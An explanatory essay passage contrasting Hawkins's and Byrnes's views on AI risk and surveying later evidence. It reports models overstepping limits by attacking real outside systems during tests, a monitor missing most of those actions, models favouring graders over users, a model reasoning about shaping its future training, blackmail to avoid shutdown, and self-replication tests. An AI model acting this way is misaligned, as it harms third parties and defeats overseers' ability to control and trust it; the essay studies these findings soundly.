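The same member proposed giving machines several goals that sometimes conflict, as animals have. For example, a machine that runs a company could lose points for every lawsuit against it. The member also argued that rewards that depend on many kinds of evidence are harder to trick. Byrnes replied in 2026 that a machine that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. He says the mixture needs to include real concern for people, and that nobody knows how to put that in. This addresses the idea that varied goals are safer in themselves, but not quite the claim about trickery. Several independent checks probably do make cheating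 harder, even if a clever enough machine could avoid some lawsuits by hiding what it had done.

Byrnes also doubts that a mixture would last in a machine that could edit its own connections. When he reads about the crates in which farmers keep pregnant pigs, he decides to stop eating pork, but his resolve later fades. If he could rewrite his brain, he might make the resolve permanent while he felt it, and then remove whatever conflicted with it. He offers this as a possibility, since no animal has ever been able to do it.

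A third suggestion, the closest to Hawkins's idea of a neocortex without an old brain, is a slice of artificial cortex that only predicts. It would have no drives and no Judge, and would answer questions such as whether it will rain next month. Another member doubted that it could answer at all without something to make it choose one output over another. Byrnes had been keen on a similar idea for a month or two. He gave it up partly because he came to think it was less safe than he had supposed, and partly because he doubted that it could be competent enough. He also expects people to want robots that do things, whatever the merits of a machine that only answers questions. Hawkins, for example, wants machines to build a habitat on Mars.

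### The debate with Sam Harris

A month before his second interview with Fridman, Hawkins argued about AI risk with Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster with a doctorate in neuroscience. In *The Future of Intelligence* (Harris, 2021), the two discussed Hawkins's theory of the brain before Harris turned to the alignment problem, or how to prevent goal misalignment. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blog post about the episode, Harris "pounded away" at him. Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers would not understand what was happening inside them. He thought such complexity would create countless ways to end up in grave danger despite everyone's best efforts.

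Hawkins answered that AI posed a risk, but not an existential one, and he again attributed people's fears to a misunderstanding of intelligence. He expected an intelligent machine to be much more like a smart computer. He said engineers could put bad things into it, just as they could make bad cars, "but we don't do that".

The blogger was not reassured, because norms that everyone takes for granted can disappear. Harris was also asking about dangers that nobody intends, but Hawkins answered by talking about what engineers choose to put into a machine. Carmakers can recall cars they mistakenly sold with faults, but only because a car has no goals that a recall would frustrate. The two men seem to have gotten stuck here, with Hawkins confident that designers will know what they have put into a machine and Harris doubting it.

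In September 2025 Harris (2025) interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Soares gave the reply that Hawkins most needs to answer. He repeated Russell's example, "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead," and said a machine needs no survival instinct to work that out.

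### Byrnes in 2025 and 2026

Byrnes, now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, wrote in *My AGI safety research* in December 2025 that he was working on the same threat as in 2019. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, he agreed with about 90 per cent of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, though he expects superintelligence to take longer than they do. When Liron Shapira asked for his probability of doom early in 2026, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he reluctantly gave 90 per cent, with caveats about what such a number means.

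That is a much stronger position than the one in his review, where he argued only that nobody should call the problem solvable before they had some idea of the solution. The coffee robot and share price examples support the weaker claim. For the stronger one, he relies on an argument about training, which Byrnes (2026) sets out at length in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence).

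Byrnes argues that a machine able to found companies or invent new sciences must have some way of finding the rare actions that work, and he knows of two that hold up in practice. The machine may imitate people, which is how he thinks large language models, the networks trained to predict text, get nearly all their abilities. Or it may search for actions that bring about certain outcomes, as in reinforcement learning and planning. Byrnes argues that this search produces ruthlessness by default, unlike imitating people who aren't ruthless, because it selects actions that score well by any available means. He also thinks only the search can take a machine far beyond what people already know.

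Byrnes fears brain-like machines, the kind Hawkins hopes to build, more than today's chatbots. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* (August 2025), Shapira summarised Byrnes's view as that language models would plateau before they became truly dangerous. In the 2026 interview, Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau" because the models keep improving, but he still expected them to fall short of the human brain in some respects.

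He also responds to the hope that an advanced machine won't want anything. He accepts that this can happen, but says that developers want their systems to carry out long and difficult projects, and that nobody would have reached the moon without wanting to. If a machine turns out to have no lasting goals, he expects its developers to treat that as a fault and keep working until they fix it.

Byrnes thinks a solution exists mainly because of the human brain. He says the brain also chooses actions through reinforcement learning and search, yet most people are not ruthless. He infers that evolution must have given people an unusual reward function, the part that corresponds to the Judge's rule, and he has spent years trying to work out how it produces compassion. He calls the training argument "very strong" and ranks it above two others, both about competition, but writes that none of the three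 is "an airtight proof" that ruthless machines will come.

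## Where the two sides part and what AI systems have shown since

Hawkins and Byrnes both think a machine could understand the world without having any goals. They disagree about whether people would be content with such a machine, and about whether it could develop goals people don't want once it is put to work. In 2021 they had little evidence to draw on besides brains and thought experiments. Engineers have since built AI systems that are relevant to both questions, but Hawkins can dispute how relevant they are because they weren't built by copying the neocortex.

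### Would people stop at a machine that only predicts?

Byrnes's doubts about a purely predictive machine come from his view that the neocortex contains many small competing models, which gain influence when their predictions come true and when they lead to reward. Without reward, models would gain influence only through accuracy. That is enough for forecasting rain, but not for predictions that make themselves true. In a brain connected to an arm, the prediction "I will move my arm" comes true whenever its model wins the competition, so its accuracy can't show whether moving the arm was a good idea.

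He believed the same was true of thinking. A machine without rewards might give quick, intuitive answers, as OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 did. But he doubted that it would learn when to break a problem into parts or give up on a dead end. He held this view tentatively and didn't want to discourage others from trying. He also thought people would settle for a predictor only if someone proved that machines that act would cause a catastrophe.

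Large language models are a fair test of this because their makers start by building something close to Hawkins's map. In the first stage, pretraining, a network predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to make the right answer more probable. After trillions of predictions, the network encodes a great deal about the world, but it has no task beyond continuing a text.

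The second stage, post-training, turns this base model into a product. Developers usually show it examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as fixing a program, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. *GLM-5* (2026), a paper on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes this kind of training on long series of actions in varied settings.

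Z.ai's GLM-5.3, launched in August 2026, shows how much the second stage can add. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but scored 50 per cent higher on Z.ai's internal coding benchmark. The company credits post-training for the gains, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai applied its earlier recipe to a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces.

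Byrnes was right about what people would do, since the leading developers keep training their models after the base model is built. But he seems to have underrated prediction. He now thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, which is much more than he expected of a predictor in 2021. Hawkins can say that the developers added the goals themselves, as he always said someone would have to. But he imagined the goals in a separate part of the machine, like the drives in the old brain. Reward training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so nobody can point to the part that contains the goals and check it.

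### Do unwanted aims appear that nobody built in?

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered that Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September assessment covers four incidents. In each test, a model was asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

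The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which released harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To test whether this belief affected its actions, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

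Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic describes the failures as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The models therefore differ from the coffee robot, which acts to stop its owner from changing its goal. They pursued a task that people had given them and went much too far, which Hawkins could reasonably call bad engineering.

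But Hawkins also asks why anyone would design a machine that behaves badly, and Mythos 5 is an example of how a company can make a model more reckless without meaning to. Anthropic trained one version on a few impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure, and another without them. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable, so the company released it. The tests available at the time didn't show how much the missing training mattered, and Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more such training had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model.

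The incidents also bear on Hawkins's faith in built-in safeguards. Anthropic checked the transcripts against a filter that blocks dangerous actions and found that it would have stopped 66 per cent of what Mythos 5 did. The model often tried other routes after a block, but only simple ones, and the company thinks the filter would have held. A separate monitor, also a language model, flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. In this case the filter would probably have worked and the more intelligent monitor failed, whereas Byrnes expects a clever machine to get around a simple safeguard.

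An AI system can act recklessly without having an aim. The best evidence of an aim nobody intended comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. The researchers tested whether a model does what it thinks its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else.

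They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain way of writing code while a rival authority, such as the developer, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then counted how often each copy wrote code in that style:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the rival prefers it

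A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that always obeyed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points. The researchers measured the gap in successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reward training continued, while the model's preferences between the other authorities stayed close to zero. In the late snapshot, whether the model kept a promise to its supervisor also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

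Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that sided with its grader against its users. The result resembles Byrnes's worry that a robot trained with a "good" button may come to want the button pressed. It's a modest version, since the snapshots came from before any safety training. The test also can't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim.

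A finding from October is closer to the coffee robot example. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models. Højmark and Newman hadn't tried to produce this behavior. They noticed it while reading transcripts of ordinary tests that did not mention training. Their best guess is that it grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning.

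GLM-5.3 seemed to treat the aims it was protecting as the ones its developers wanted. In *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, the blogger N8 Programs (2026) quotes the model calling resistance to shutdown a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced". Hawkins could take some comfort from a machine that argues against self-preservation. Højmark and Newman are more concerned that a model with bad aims could use the same reasoning to keep them through training.

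Harmful behaviour can come from pretraining as well as from training by reward. In earlier experiments, language models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to pretraining. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations. They argue that when the model had to act through software tools instead, it treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in such stories. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs improved Claude's conduct.

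This explanation fits neither side's argument well. Hawkins says a map has no desires, but a map of human writing includes characters who have them, and a system that continues text can imitate one. Byrnes expects ruthlessness to come from searching for high scores, not from imitation, but here imitation seems to have been the main source.

The same research partly supports Hawkins, because it shows that training can greatly improve a model's conduct. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the researchers included explanations of the model's values in the examples, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that no Claude model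 from Haiku 4.5 onwards blackmailed anyone in the test.

A perfect score on one test doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere, though. Training on cases that closely resembled the test did not improve results on separate audits. The better methods did improve them, and the benefits survived further reinforcement learning. But that later training was meant to make the model harmless, so the result is weaker evidence of what happens when a company rewards a model for finishing difficult work. Anthropic's checks before release also gave no warning of the recklessness behind the break-ins.

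### Can a machine be intelligent without being able to copy itself?

Hawkins assumes engineers would have to add self-replication, and he pictures a factory that mines its own materials. But to copy itself, a program needs only its files and a computer that can run them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates whether a system tries to copy itself from whether it would succeed, much as Hawkins would, and measures only the second. The website Live in the Future reported a success rate of 81 per cent, up from 6 per cent. The researchers had told the models to replicate and left the target computers vulnerable.

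Other evidence is more mixed. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues judged that five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) weighs that study against another from 2025 and calls the evidence speculative. No model in either study kept itself running without help under realistic conditions, such as having to find resources and avoid detection.

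A language model's intelligence is hard to separate from its ability to replicate, because the skills it needs to copy itself are largely the ones that make it useful on a computer. Those skills improve even when nobody sets out to build a replicator, so Hawkins's rule against ever creating a self-replicating system is difficult to follow in software. A model that can copy itself may still have no drive to do so. The May 2026 study doesn't test for such a drive, and in Anthropic's incidents each model worked alone.

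Companies have moved away from treating replication as a special danger. Anthropic originally made it a trigger for stricter safeguards in its safety policy, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. Yet Anthropic has reported that small models may be only months from being able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens. Hawkins wanted society to regulate self-replication, so he would presumably not welcome the change.

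His argument from evolution holds up better in one respect. Exact copies of a program don't vary, so copying alone wouldn't produce a desire to dominate anyone. But reinforcement learning also selects some traits over others, so a machine that never copies itself can still acquire tendencies its makers didn't choose. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Training selects for a high score, so any interest in survival would have to arise as a means to something else.

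### Do language models count as evidence?

Hawkins doesn't think today's chatbots are intelligent. In an interview with the Chinese outlet Jiemian News after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 (Sima, *AI will not destroy humanity*), he said that chatbots "only know the statistics of text" and can't understand the world as people do without moving through it and touching things. He attributed recent progress mostly to larger datasets and expected people to become as comfortable with language models as they are with calculators.

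His view of the risk had not changed. He mentioned misinformation and warfare, but said, "I don't see any direct existential risk through AI," and referred readers to his book. He was not against language models, and noted that Numenta had developed technology to make them cheaper to run. In Lenovo's *Life with Machines Ep. #14*, a summary of another interview, he argues that deep learning is "just fancy pattern matching". The Trajectory's *Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us* discusses his hope that machines will carry knowledge beyond humanity.

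A system can cause harm without understanding a coffee cup as people do, though Hawkins may be right that language models lack something the brain has. In Anthropic's incidents, the models worked towards a result for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time, which is hard to describe as playing back text. If such systems don't count as intelligent, Hawkins's argument that intelligence is harmless on its own doesn't show that they are harmless, and his general statement that AI "will not turn on us" would need other support.

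A better reply for Hawkins is that his design separates the model of the world from the source of the machine's motives, so engineers might be able to inspect those motives in a way they can't with a language model. However, Byrnes argues that the Judge in such a machine would gradually accumulate scores for patterns it can't interpret, which would make the machine's motives hard to inspect too.

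The closest thing to the machine Hawkins wants is Monty, the Thousand Brains Project's software. In the experiments in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Monty learns the shapes of household objects by moving a sensor over them in simulation, then recognises the objects and their orientation. When several answers remain possible, it can use its models to choose where to move the sensor next. This gives it a goal of a sort, but the goal lasts only until Monty has identified the object, and it comes from a procedure the designers supplied.

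Hawkins would predict that Monty won't develop a wish to survive, and nothing about it suggests that it will. But recognising a mug doesn't require the long chains of planning that worry Byrnes. Unlike language models, Monty runs on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips that suit conventional neural networks, according to a contributor to *David Eagleman Podcast with Jeff Hawkins*, a discussion on the project's forum. If a far more capable version could still run on ordinary processors, it would have many more computers to copy itself to.
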